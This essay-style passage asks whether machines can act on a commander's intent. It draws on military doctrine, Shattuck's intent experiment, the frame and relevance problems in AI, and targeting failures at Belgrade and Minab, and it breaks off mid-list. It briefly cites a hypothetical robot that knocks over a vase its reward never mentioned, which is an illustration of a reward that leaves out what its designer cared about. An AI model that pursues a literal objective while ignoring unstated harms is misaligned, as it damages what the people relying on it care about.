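# Can machines grasp a commander's intent? Tacit knowledge, relevance and the frame problem

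## What a commander's intent is, and how often officers grasp it

Commander's intent is a short statement, usually part of a military order, of why an operation takes place and what the situation should look like when it ends. It is useful when the plan no longer fits the situation, for example when a platoon finds its road flooded or the enemy already gone. The platoon's leader can then use the intent to decide what to do. Much of what goes into that decision is not written in any order, such as shared training, familiarity with a particular commander, and a sense of which surprises matter.

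People disagree about whether a machine can take an order in this way. Some argue that machines cannot handle intent once events depart from the plan, because they have only what people write down for them, and nobody can write down everything a subordinate brings to an order. The usual reply is that models trained on very large amounts of data pick up the missing background without anyone writing it down. Both sides tend to assume that officers themselves grasp their commanders' intent, but when researchers measured how often they do, the officers did poorly.

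### Order, task, purpose, end state

An order is a commander's binding instruction to a subordinate. Its central line, the mission, joins a task to a purpose. The *task* is the action the subordinate must carry out, and the *purpose* is the reason for it, generally some effect on another unit's operation. The *end state* is the set of conditions that should hold once the work is done. *Commander's Intent Redux* (Rolls, 2025) gives an example order for a Canadian battle group. The group must seize two river crossings (task) so that a second battle group can pass through and carry the main attack (purpose). The operation ends with both crossings in friendly hands and the first group ready to let the second one through (end state).

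The Canadian Army's 2007 manual on command, which Rolls quotes, defines commander's intent as a clear and concise statement of what the commander hopes to achieve, together with the end state, the criteria for success and the risk the commander accepts. Subordinates two levels down must understand it, so that they can still act "when a plan no longer applies". The magazine *Armchair General* (2008) illustrated the reason for the two-level rule with another river crossing. A company's mission may be to help a neighbouring company across, while the broader purpose is to open a corridor for a battalion coming up behind. A company commander who knows only the first purpose will go on helping the neighbour after the corridor has closed.

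There is less agreement on what else the statement should contain. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people decide under pressure, proposed seven ingredients: the purpose, an image of the desired outcome, the sequence of the plan, the rationale for the plan, the key decisions, the constraints, and the "anti-goals", his word for outcomes the commander wants to avoid. Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command*, compared Klein's work with two later studies. Klein had analyzed 35 intent statements from exercises at the US Army's National Training Center. An Australian study asked 76 officers to rate the ingredients, and a British one asked 103 serving personnel, nearly all from the army, to name their own.

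Objectives and end state came top in all three countries. Only eight of the 35 American statements gave the higher-level goals that the two-level rule requires (Rolls puts the share at 19%), while more than a third of the statements' content was details of the plan, which the order sets out elsewhere. Anti-goals, the things a commander does not want, came last and seem to be left out most often. The Australians rated them least important, the Americans used them least, and the British respondents did not come up with the category at all.

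Rolls would go further and delete the intent paragraph. He points out that Canadian orders had none for most of the twentieth century. Field Marshal Slim, who commanded in Burma in the Second World War, had others write his orders but always drafted the "intention" himself, a short paragraph that corresponds to what armies now call the mission. Rolls objects to the intent's placement and length, but he too thinks the purpose still holds when the task becomes impossible.

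*Mission command* requires subordinates to understand their commander's intent, because they are told what to achieve and why, and decide for themselves how. Colonel Bernd Horn's chapter in Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008) gives it three tenets: understanding the superior's intent, accepting responsibility for fulfilling it, and deciding in time. The idea is older than the term. Stewart repeats a story about a Prussian major who defended a tactical blunder by saying he had followed his superior's order as if it came from the king. Prince Frederick Charles answered that the king had made him a major in the belief that he would know when not to obey. Armies give this freedom to people they have trained and have some reason to trust. Horn cautions that inexperienced subordinates, or coalition troops with different training, may be unable to work this way, and that some emergencies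 call for plain instructions.

### The bridge

Suppose a ground unit of a few uncrewed armed vehicles is ordered to hold a bridge until 0600 so that the brigade can cross. The task is to hold the bridge and the purpose is to let the brigade cross. The order leaves out the end state, which is presumably a brigade on the far bank. It is a good order by the standards of the statements Klein collected because it gives the reason, but it still leaves a great deal unsaid.

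- The bridge must stay usable. A unit that blows up the span, or leaves burning wrecks across it, has kept the enemy off the bridge and ruined the crossing.
- "0600" stands for somebody's estimate of when the brigade will be over. If the brigade runs two hours late, a unit that leaves on time has kept to the letter of the order and defeated its purpose. If the brigade has switched to a ford upstream, holding on until 0600 serves nobody.
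- Friendly engineers who arrive early to check what weight the bridge will bear are not the brigade, and the unit had better let them on.
- Refugees may reach the bridge at 0300. They are neither the enemy nor the brigade, and there are things that must not happen to them whatever the timetable.

A human lieutenant would be slightly insulted to have the first of these spelled out. Doctrine sometimes makes an unstated expectation explicit. *Armchair General* noted that the US Army's 2008 operations manual added civil considerations to the desired end state, which gives the order's format a place for the refugees. The commander must still think of them when writing the order and guess roughly what form the problem will take.

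### Explicit and implicit intent

Two defence scientists in Toronto, Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, supplied the terms that most research on the subject now uses. In *Redefining Command and Control* (2000), they argued that work on military command had focused on technology and neglected people. In their chapter on common intent in *The Operational Art* (2006), they define intent as an aim or purpose "with all of its associated connotations" and divide it into two parts. *Explicit* intent is the stated objective and any elaboration the commander adds. *Implicit* intent is left unexpressed "for reasons of expediency", and the commander assumes that subordinates understand it. Implicit intent limits what they may do when something unexpected happens, but does not direct them to any one action.

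The 2000 account describes this as an iceberg, or a pyramid. Orders, briefings, questions and answers form the visible tip. Below it lie three layers of expectation: a personal one from individual experience, a military one from doctrine and tradition, and a cultural one from social norms and moral values. Understanding the bridge order requires all three. It takes personal knowledge to know that this commander always pads her timings by an hour, and military knowledge to know that "hold", in an order about a crossing, means keeping it crossable. Deciding what to do about the refugees depends partly on law and doctrine and partly on ordinary decency.

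The iceberg picture implies that the deeper a layer is, the more influence it has. Bryant, Blais and Baranski, colleagues of Pigeau and McCann who reviewed the framework in Stouffer and Farley's volume, observe that nobody has shown this, that the three layers shape one another, and that common intent still needed a validated measure. The distinction between said and unsaid intent survives this criticism, but the relative weight of the layers is a guess.

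The 2006 chapter's account of what the unstated part of intent does is more useful for the question of machines. Any open-ended military problem has endlessly many possible solutions, and legal, professional and ethical principles rule out most of them before any order arrives. The commander's explicit intent then indicates a region within what is left, and subordinates search that region for themselves. If the commander cannot count on subordinates to share the principles, she must also spell out what not to do. Pigeau and McCann remark that this takes a very long time, since unacceptable solutions greatly outnumber acceptable ones. The uncrewed unit at the bridge is a subordinate of this kind, unless it has picked up the principles some other way.

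On their view, subordinates need comparable reasoning ability and commitment as well as knowledge. Reasoning ability matters because even a well-bounded space takes skill to search quickly. The need for commitment is illustrated by the work-to-rule, a form of industrial action in which employees understand the firm's purpose perfectly but withhold their commitment to it, doing exactly what the regulations require until the firm comes to a halt. A complete match of intent between a commander and everyone below is "probably impossible", since it would require a unit of clones.

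Pigeau and McCann also hold that machines cannot command. Their 2002 article, *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control*, rests on what they call a fundamental assumption, that "only humans command". They argue that only humans can think flexibly and innovatively enough to handle unexpected problems, accept responsibility for success or failure, and have the drive to turn satisfactory performance into outstanding performance. They define command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission", and control as the structures and processes, from rules of engagement to weapon systems, that command devises in order to work and to manage risk. By these definitions, a rifleman is commanding if he decides for himself when to fire, but only controlling if he fires and stops on another person's orders.

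Because the definition of command includes the word "human", no experiment could show a machine commanding, so the slogan cannot settle whether a machine can grasp an intent. The reasons behind the slogan can be examined separately. The claim about flexible thinking is empirical and could turn out to be false of some machine. The claim about responsibility is different, because it would be a reason for caution even about a machine that read every order correctly. They argue that an automated system with authority to act has power but cannot answer for its use, which they class as "dangerous command", while the human who remains answerable has lost some of the power, which they class as "ineffectual command". A machine confined to control, however, could not fully carry out an order that gives a purpose and leaves the method open. Such an order requires the receiver to change procedures when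 the situation demands it, and in the 2002 scheme changing procedures is commanding.

### What "grasping" an intent could mean

People who disagree about whether machines can grasp an intent often have different achievements in mind.

The least demanding form of grasping an intent is repeating it. Armies check for this in briefings where subordinates say back what they have understood, and the check is useful because intent degrades quickly as it passes down the chain of command. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Horn, then commanding a battalion-sized unit, gave what he thought were full and clear orders on probable tasks, locations and notice to move. Months later he saw the three-line version that one platoon commander had passed on: no idea what is happening, be prepared to move, could be anywhere. But a unit that repeats "hold the bridge until 0600 so that the brigade can cross"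 has not shown what it will do at 0605 if the brigade is still crossing.

A second achievement is predicting what the commander would want in a case the order does not mention. Andrew Leggatt tested something close to this in a large multinational headquarters exercise, which Keith Stewart reviews in Stouffer and Farley's volume. More than 100 participants judged whether statements were true or false in the light of the commander's intent. The commander had helped to word the statements. Accuracy was about 70%, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. Participants who worked closest to the commander were better at rejecting false statements, but about the same as the others at recognising true ones. Stewart hypothesises that this is because orders say what a commander wants and seldom what he does not want, so spotting a false statement depends more on what is left unsaid. He asks for more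 information about the false statements. His hypothesis fits rather well with the neglect of anti-goals in written intent.

Officers must also act on the intent, in limited time and with the means they have. In August 1994 the Canadian commander of the UN mission in Rwanda heard of mass killings in the southeast of the country. Short of troops, he sent a single platoon with a simple directive to provide a presence, raise the population's confidence, and find out whether the reports were true. Fewer than 40 soldiers patrolled so constantly that local officials believed a company or two had arrived, and people began returning to deserted villages. Horn presents this as a triumph of clear intent. It is one officer's account of a success, without a comparison, but it shows that acting on an intent takes more than understanding it, since the directive as he reports it did not include making the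 platoon look larger than it was.

The last and strictest sense requires doing the right thing for the right reason. The uncrewed unit might stay at the bridge past 0600 because it has inferred that the brigade is late, or because its clock is slow. The brigade gets across either way, so an observer who scores only outcomes would record a success in both cases. But on another night the slow clock will keep the unit at a bridge it ought to have left. This distinction considerably changes estimates of how often real officers grasp an intent.

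### Shattuck's experiment

Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army lieutenant colonel who taught behavioural science at West Point, counted how often officers in four active-duty battalions grasped their commander's intent. In *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods (2000) applied his general picture of the problem to air traffic control and nuclear power plants as well as armies. A remote supervisor gives plans to people on the spot, but local conditions vary in ways the plans do not cover, so they must adapt by relying on what they take the supervisor to intend.

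Two of the battalions were armour, one was mechanised infantry and one was a ground cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, adapted from a real training scenario, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their orders and brief them back. The battalion commanders knew that the study was about intent, but the company commanders believed they were practising writing orders.

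An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one report, events prevented the company from carrying out its specific task, though it could still serve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, the company had succeeded with little trouble and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander first said how he expected his company commanders to respond. The company commanders then gave their answers, and the battalion commander judged each answer against what he had expected. With four battalions, four company commanders in each and two reports per battalion, there were 32 episodes.

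The battalion commanders counted 17 of the 32 as matches, and Shattuck then examined the reasoning behind them. In three episodes, the company commander had reached the expected decision by misreading the information he had. In three others, his decision differed substantially from the battalion commander's own, but the battalion commander counted it as a match because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding those six leaves 11 matches.

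| What counts as a match | Episodes | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battalion commander accepted the answer | 17 of 32 | 53% | 36–69% |
| The same, minus three lucky matches | 14 of 32 | 44% | 28–61% |
| The same, minus three loose matches as well | 11 of 32 | 34% | 20–52% |

The intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because Wilson's formula treats the 32 episodes as independent, while each company commander supplied two and each battalion commander judged eight. The officers also all came from one army, before 2000, and were doing a paper exercise in garrison. Real operations would add fear and fatigue, and might also sharpen attention.

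Stewart's more basic objection is that the battalion commanders in Shattuck's study seem to have judged whether an answer matched their own solution, rather than whether it fell within their intent, which is a more generous test. Stewart connects this to a difference between armies that two American analysts, Alberts and Hayes, had described. In a "problem-solving" army, as they characterise the American one, intent points to a particular solution. In a "problem-bounding" army, such as the British, intent sets limits, and any solution within them is acceptable. Suppose the commander had pictured vehicles at the near end of the bridge, but an officer kept the enemy away by holding the high ground on the far bank. The officer's answer would fail if judged against the commander's solution and pass if judged against the commander's intent.

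The objection is a good one, and it makes 34% the least reliable of the three figures. The loose matches that Shattuck excluded are the cases in which the commander recognised his purpose in a plan that was not his own. Rolls, who cites the study in support of abolishing the intent paragraph, gives only the 34%. If grasping an intent strictly requires having the right reason, 44% is arguably the better figure, since it excludes the lucky matches and keeps the loose ones. Some of the 15 answers that the commanders rejected may also have fit their intent, but nobody went back to check.

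Shattuck's description of what went wrong suggests that they cannot all have done so. One company commander chose to move his unit to a new position when there was no time, and the enemy would have caught it in the flank on the way. That decision would be wrong however it was scored. A few officers would not act until they had more information. Others had reports on the state of enemy units but left them out of their picture of the battle. Some stuck to their assigned mission when a major unforeseen event next door put the larger objective at risk, as the bridge unit would by packing up at 0600 with the brigade still on the road. In other cases, the two levels of command understood a doctrinal term, such as "delay", differently. The officers who matched tended to begin by establishing where friendly and enemy forces were, went back to the intent statement and the procedures in the order,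 and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before moving. Those who did not match generally never mentioned the intent statement.

Shattuck judged that, for both kinds of situation report, the statement of intent held enough information to help the company commander respond. So poor wording did not cause most of the failures, and a longer or better statement would have done little for an officer who did not consult the one he had. Several of these officers went wrong even though they had the stated intent, which suggests that the unstated part is not the whole difficulty.

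Familiarity did not visibly help either. The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for anything from one week to 21 months, and time served showed no link with matching. Pigeau and McCann's theory suggests there should be one, since implicit intent is supposed to pass through long contact. Commanders expect it too. Pigeau and McCann describe a study in which Peder Beausang asked 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior commanders to graph the effort they put into making their intent clear over a year-long operation. Most drew a high line for the first four to six months and a falling one after that. Pigeau and McCann take this to mean that commanders grew confident that their subordinates read them correctly. Shattuck's data give no sign that this confidence is justified, but sixteen officers are far too few to rule out a moderate effect of time. A strong effect would probably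 have shown.

### The argument against machines

The case that machines cannot be trusted with intent does not depend on officers being good at it. In its most careful form it goes like this:

1. Acting on an intent in a situation nobody foresaw takes knowledge that the order does not state.
2. No *specification* can list that knowledge. A specification here means everything that people write down for a machine in advance: rules, goals, constraints, formal orders.
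3. No rule settles in advance which facts will turn out to be relevant.
4. Some of the knowledge is tacit, which is to say that people use it and cannot put it into words.
5. A machine has only what people specify for it, or else it learns too little of the rest.

Nobody can rely on a machine to act on a commander's intent when the situation has an important feature that the order's author did not foresee and the machine's training data did not cover.

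The first premise has good support from the military literature, and the bridge makes it hard to deny. The next three are about the limits of writing things down and of fixing rules ahead of time. A human who had only the order would run into the same limits, which is one reason armies spend years on training and shared exercises. Only the fifth premise sets machines apart, and it offers two alternatives. The first describes a machine that runs on hand-written rules. The second is that learned models, systems whose behaviour comes from training on data, don't absorb enough. This is an empirical claim, and someone who accepts the other four premises can still reject it.

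The conclusion also concerns reliance, which is a matter of degree and so needs a standard. If the standard is an officer who always knows what the commander would want, Shattuck's company commanders fail it, as do the machines. A fairer standard is how trained officers perform when given the same orders and the same surprises, and Shattuck's experiment could be used to test a machine with few changes. Responsibility would remain a separate matter, because on Pigeau and McCann's account a machine unit that handled the late brigade, the engineers and the refugees just as its commander wished would still be unable to answer for its actions.

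## Why an order cannot list every exception

The argument's second premise, that no specification can list everything a subordinate needs to know, came up in artificial intelligence as early as 1969. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove in formal logic that a person who looks up a number and dials it will get into conversation. They could not complete the proof because their premises did not imply that someone who has a telephone still has it after consulting the phone book. They added the missing premise and noted that longer chains of actions would need a great many more like it.

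They called the problem of describing an action's effects in logic, without listing everything the action leaves unchanged, the frame problem. Philosophers later used the name for the wider problem of how an agent picks out what matters, the relevance problem, so the original is better called the logical frame problem.

### Painting and moving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* sets out the difficulty with two rules:

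- After someone paints x in colour c, x has colour c.
- After someone moves x to place p, x is at p.

Suppose we have one rule that painting an object gives it the colour of the paint, and another that carrying an object somewhere puts it in that place. A red object starts out in the house. Someone paints it blue and then carries it into the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden, but the rules only establish that it is in the garden. They establish that it was blue just after it was painted, but they don't exclude the possibility that carrying it outdoors changed its colour.

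The obvious repair is to write down the non-effects as well, by stating that moving a thing does not change its colour and that painting it does not change its place. Logicians call such statements *frame axioms*. Two are enough here, but the number grows quickly. With M actions and N properties there are M × N pairs, and since most actions change very little, almost every pair needs its own axiom. For the uncrewed unit at the bridge, one axiom would state that turning a turret does not change the depth of the river. A modest machine with 20 actions and 200 properties has 4,000 pairs. If each action changes three properties, 60 pairs need no frame axiom and the other 3,940 do.

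People instead assume that a thing stays as it was unless they have reason to believe it changed. It would be natural to give the machine the same default, which the literature calls the common sense law of inertia, but classical logic cannot express it. In classical logic, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when you add another premise (logicians call this monotonicity), whereas a conclusion drawn by default must be open to withdrawal when new information arrives. For example, it is reasonable to believe that A is still blue in the garden until you learn that A was dipped in white paint on the way there. You could add the paint to the rule as an exception, but you would also have to add every other exception before anyone could use the rule, and there is no end to them.

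Researchers therefore built logics in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. McCarthy's version, circumscription, amounts to assuming that as little is out of the ordinary as the known facts allow. For reasoning about change, this means choosing the history in which the fewest things change.

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, both at Yale, showed in 1987 that a machine that picks the history with the fewest changes can fail on a very short story. Fred is alive and a gun is empty. Somebody loads the gun, waits a moment, and shoots at Fred. In the history everyone expects, the gun becomes loaded and Fred dies, which is two changes. In another history, the gun becomes loaded, then becomes unloaded during the wait for no reason, and Fred survives. That is also two changes, so the machine cannot choose between the histories and cannot conclude that shooting Fred kills him.

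The solutions to the Yale shooting problem are based on what causes a change instead of on the number of changes. Raymond Reiter's version uses one statement for each property, which covers everything that can alter that property and is treated as exhaustive. For example, a thing has colour c after an action if the action was painting it c, or if it already had colour c and the action was not painting it some other colour. A gun becomes unloaded only if someone unloads or fires it. Waiting is neither of these, so the gun is still loaded when the shot comes. The machine with 20 actions and 200 properties now needs about 200 such statements, plus 20 more for when each action is possible, instead of nearly 4,000.

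A full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved". For about twenty-five years, then, the frame problem in its original sense has not been a good argument that machines cannot handle intent.

### What the solution leaves to the author

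The saving depends on the list of causes being exhaustive. Reiter's statement about colour is short because somebody has guaranteed that nothing except painting alters a colour. Until somebody amends the statement to account for the pot of paint, the machine will validly infer that the object is still blue. The author no longer has to list what each action leaves unchanged, but still has to list everything that could alter each property that matters.

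Exceptions are hard to list in war. The default assumption that things stay as they were is usually right because most actions change little, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that some change a great deal. Setting off a bomb is an obvious example. Other people also cause many of the changes on a battlefield, out of sight of the unit that needs to know about them.

Fodor also objected that "most things stay the same" is true only for a sensible choice of properties. If every particle counts as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is running, switching the refrigerator off changes every particle in the universe. The uncrewed unit could run into a mild form of this problem. If it records whether the bridge is standing but not how much weight it can bear, a night of shelling may make the bridge useless to a tank without changing anything in the records.

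### Belgrade and Minab

Military databases use the same default, in which an entry stands until somebody changes it. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. That July, the CIA's director gave Congress a more complicated explanation than the usual one, which is that the agency had an old map. His testimony was published as Tenet (1999), *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*.

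The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. The CIA had its street address but needed coordinates. An officer worked from three maps, none of which showed the building, and used a land-navigation technique that gives only an approximate position. He chose a building about 300 metres from the right one, which was the Chinese embassy. Staff then ran the coordinates through several databases to check for embassies, hospitals or schools nearby. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy still gave its pre-1996 location, about four miles away, so the check found nothing.

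American officials had visited the new embassy several times. Some CIA employees knew where it was, but nobody asked them because nobody was looking for an embassy. A 1997 report on another subject gave the right address, but nobody copied it into the databases. Tenet told the committee that the databases catalogue targets, not "non-targets", and that keeping them current for cities around the globe is impossible. He thought critics made too much of the 1997 map because the databases were what mattered. The person who came nearest to stopping the strike had no responsibility for it, but happened to remember that the agency it was meant to hit had its headquarters a block away. He telephoned the task force in Naples three days beforehand and again on the night of the strike, when the aircraft was already on its way.

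Beijing rejected the claim that the strike was an accident, the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported. Tenet had an obvious interest in calling it a blunder rather than a deliberate attack, though an account in which his agency fails at every stage is hardly flattering. If he is right, a flawless logical reasoner would also have approved the strike, because the default should lead it to conclude from those records that the embassy had not moved.

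An American strike in 2026 seems to have gone wrong in a similar way. On 28 February, the first day of the war with Iran, the United States hit an elementary school in Minab. Counts of the dead run from more than 150 to nearly 200, most of them children. Satellite images show that the school and a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base formed a single compound in 2013 and that a fence separated them by 2016, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The American record still described the site as a naval facility. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that an analyst had noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. The building came up for review several more times, but nobody corrected the entry.

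The sensible fix for a default like this is to let facts expire unless someone renews them. A safeguard of this kind was apparently in place at Minab. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports, citing a CNN investigation, that the targeting platform flagged old records for checking but commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that some staff had expected Maven, the software that gathers intelligence for targeting, to pick out old or conflicting information. It did not, and there is no evidence that it malfunctioned. If that is right, staff relied on Maven to catch errors in its own records when nobody had made sure that it could.

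These details come from unnamed officials. The Pentagon plans to withhold its inquiry report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

### Exceptions to the bridge order

Knowing that the world has stayed the same is not enough to know that an action will work, because no one can list every condition this depends on. This is the qualification problem. McCarthy's example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. You can keep adding conditions until the rule for using the boat is almost impossible to apply, and the next reader will still think of one you missed.

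McCarthy and Hayes had already met this problem in the telephone proof. They listed seven things that could go wrong with the call, including a page torn out of the phone book, a blind caller and a breakdown of the phone system, and saw that the list could go on indefinitely. They tentatively suggested writing that such calls *normally* get through. The machine may then conclude that this one probably will, unless it holds some statement to the contrary. This is an advance because it allows a machine to act without a complete list of exceptions. But a torn page will stop the machine from drawing that conclusion only if somebody has connected torn pages with failed calls.

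Each exception that a careful author adds to the bridge order needs exceptions of its own. If the brigade is late, the unit should stay until it is across, unless the brigade has taken such losses that it is turning back. The unit should leave if the brigade has gone to the ford, unless a rearguard still needs the bridge or the message about the ford came from a captured radio. It should let the engineers on, unless they are the enemy in borrowed uniforms, and let the refugees cross, unless they are walking towards a minefield on the far bank. It should keep the span intact, but if enemy tanks are about to take it, whether the commander would want it blown up may depend on whether another brigade needs it tomorrow.

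The exceptions also conflict with one another, for instance when the refugees are halfway across as the brigade arrives. Ten exceptions make 45 pairs, and any pair might conflict in a way that neither exception resolves.

Eventually the author gives up listing exceptions and writes "or whenever holding the bridge no longer helps the brigade". This covers nearly everything on the list, but it only restates the order's purpose, and it doesn't help a machine that cannot already work out what helps the brigade. So the list either stops at an arbitrary point or ends in a phrase that requires the judgement the list was meant to replace. The second premise holds, at least for lists.

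### Orders in a formal language

From about 2000, American researchers and then their NATO partners worked on Battle Management Language, a formal way of writing orders so that command systems, simulations and eventually robots could process them without a person retyping free text. Michael Hieb and Ulrich Schade gave it a grammar, which they extended to the commander's intent in *Formalizing Command Intent Through Development of a Command and Control Grammar* (2007). A task in this grammar has slots for a verb, who gives the order, who carries it out, where, when it starts and ends, why, and a label that other lines can use to refer to it. The intent similarly has slots for the wider purpose, the key tasks and the end state.

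The bridge order fits quite well. The verb is "hold", the end time is 0600, and the "why" slot can refer by label to the brigade's own crossing. Because that label links the hold to the crossing, a program can extend the hold if the brigade reports a delay, which solves the problem at 0605.

The grammar can represent a dependence between tasks because somebody foresaw it and made a slot for it. The order will not mention the refugees unless its author thinks of them. A fixed vocabulary settles which verbs an order may contain, but not everything a verb implies in a particular order. Those implications stay in doctrine manuals and officers' heads. Anything that does not fit the slots is either left out or written as free text, which a program using the grammar can store and pass on but cannot act on. The grammar makes the explicit instructions exact but does not capture most of the implicit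 intent.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists reached a similar conclusion about contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Real contracts never do, because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and a court could not verify some of the things the parties care about. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and economics, treat the reward that a designer sets for a robot as an incomplete contract.

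Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. A vase stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the designer never mentioned it. A human worker with the same instructions would walk round the vase, even though the worker's contract does not mention it either, because law, custom and ordinary expectations supply the missing term. They conclude that researchers should try to build machines that can draw on these outside sources as people do.

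If they are right, the second premise is a weaker argument against machines than it first appears. Instructions between people are normally incomplete, and lieutenants manage with them at least some of the time. The premise counts against a machine only if the machine cannot find the missing terms outside the order.

Trying to close the gaps with more precise targets can also distort effort. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives tied to what an employer can measure draw effort away from what the employer cannot measure. A unit scored only on being at the bridge at 0600 has no incentive to care what condition the bridge is in. The comparison with contracts is imperfect, since contracting parties often want different things, while a subordinate should want what the commander wants. Contracting parties can also renegotiate or go to court afterwards, which is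 of little use to a subordinate who must act immediately.

### Good enough for a narrow task

None of this shows that a machine needs a complete specification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that logic-based AI succeeded in narrow domains, such as chess, where the designers know in advance which facts could matter. It adds that engineers who only want useful programs can ignore most of the philosophers' objections. Some military jobs are nearly as narrow. A sensor that counts and reports the vehicles crossing the bridge can fail in ways nobody listed, but the likely failures are few and the damage is usually small. The risk of using a machine for such a job depends on how often unlisted exceptions come up and how much damage they do.

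Past frequencies are a poor guide, though, when an enemy can cause the exceptions. Once he learns that the unit leaves at 0600 whatever the brigade is doing, an attack at 0601 is no longer rare. A low error rate can also include a very serious error. Tenet reminded the committee that the allies had flown thousands of sorties over 78 days and struck many hundreds of targets with very few mistakes. By that measure the target checks worked well, even though one of the few mistakes was the bombing of an embassy.

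The bridge is a harder case than the sensor. The commander can narrow the task by taking decisions away from the unit, for example by forbidding it to fire without permission. But she has no such control over the engineers, the refugees or the brigade's timetable, and they may combine in ways her order does not cover.

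## How an agent could tell what is relevant

If nobody can write out every exception to the bridge order, the unit has to notice which events of the night matter. The argument's third premise, the relevance problem, is that no rule settles in advance which facts will be relevant. A unit could receive every fact it needed and still drive away at 0600 with the brigade on the road, because it failed to connect one of those facts with its order.

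### Three robots and a bomb

The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off. The bomb is also on the wagon. R1 has that fact in its memory, but it has worked out only the intended effect of pulling the wagon and has no procedure for checking the other effects.

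Its designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. R1D1 proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes while it is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. It might eventually have worked out how the plan would affect the bomb, but it could not consider the important consequences first or skip the irrelevant ones.

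The designers give a third robot, R2D1, a method for labelling each consequence as relevant or irrelevant. R2D1 sits outside the room and does nothing. When they shout at it, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant consequences, putting each one on a list as soon as it finds it. Then the bomb goes off. R2D1 may have labelled every consequence on the list correctly, but it had no way to ignore one without examining it first.

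In the story, R2D1's designers have somehow given it a working test of relevance, and the robot fails because the test takes too long to apply. Whether anyone could write such a test is a separate question. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, also treats these as two problems. One is how an agent keeps the amount it considers small enough to handle, and the other is how it comes to consider mostly the right things. A faster computer helps mainly with the first.

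More knowledge does not remove the difficulty either. Dennett imagines an R1D1 with perfect knowledge of the probabilities. It believes that the wheels will make a noise with probability 0.7864, that there are almost certainly no live elephants in the room, and that the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997. It still has to pick out the belief about the bomb from all the others. "A walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff", Dennett writes, unless its design lets it find the right bits of knowledge at the right times. The CYC project tried to build something like this encyclopedia. According to *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, its staff typed in more than a million everyday facts in the first six years, such as that water flows downhill. Like Dennett, the article objects that raw facts are useless to a machine with no mechanism for applying them.

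One of two repairs Dennett considers is to add statements about relevance to the machine's logic. He quotes an objection from Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence. Because the logic is monotonic, the machine would still derive everything it derived before, along with statements that most of it was irrelevant.

The other repair is to store typical situations, with what to expect and what to watch for in each. Minsky called these frames, and Roger Schank called a similar device scripts. Military drills do much the same for soldiers. A script for holding a crossing could include watching both banks, reporting vehicles and expecting engineers. Dennett grants that such systems behave naturally when events go as expected, but otherwise they cannot recover gracefully and resemble insects repeating a fixed routine. A designer can patch each failure afterwards, but Dennett thought the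 problem would remain until the systems could learn from their own errors without a designer's help.

### Anything could matter

Jerry Fodor made the strongest case that no computer can solve the problem. He claimed that when an agent works out the consequences of an action, anything could turn out to be relevant, just as any observation may turn out to bear on a scientific theory. In Chow's example, tonight's football result seems unrelated to whether there is beer in your friend's fridge, but it becomes good evidence if you know that his team played tonight and that he drinks too much whenever it wins. Which facts are relevant to a question depends on what else you believe, so no one can determine them beforehand.

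Fodor called the resulting difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". An agent may miss the fact that matters if it stops early, but it will never act if it waits until it has checked everything.

His full argument, as Chow reconstructs it, has three steps:

- Judging relevance can require an agent to consult its whole system of beliefs.
- A computer works on the local form of its symbols, one piece at a time, so it can take account of the whole only by going through an impossible amount of material.
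- People judge relevance quickly and reasonably well.

Fodor concluded that this part of human thinking cannot be computation. He was arguing about the human mind, but if he is right, a computer at the bridge could not do what the lieutenant does, no matter how much anyone wrote down for it.

As people often reply, having access to everything need not be slow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can search billions of pages and find every one containing both "banana" and "mandolin" almost at once. But somebody had to think of typing those two words, just as somebody at the CIA would have had to think of asking about an embassy.

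### A hundred reports

Suppose the unit at the bridge receives a hundred reports between midnight and 0500. Most are radio checks, weather, fuel states and sightings of vehicles, and one corrects yesterday's ration count. Three of them bear on the order:

- A recovery vehicle has set out for a broken-down tank transporter at a crossroads 20 km away. The crossroads is on the brigade's route, so the brigade will be late.
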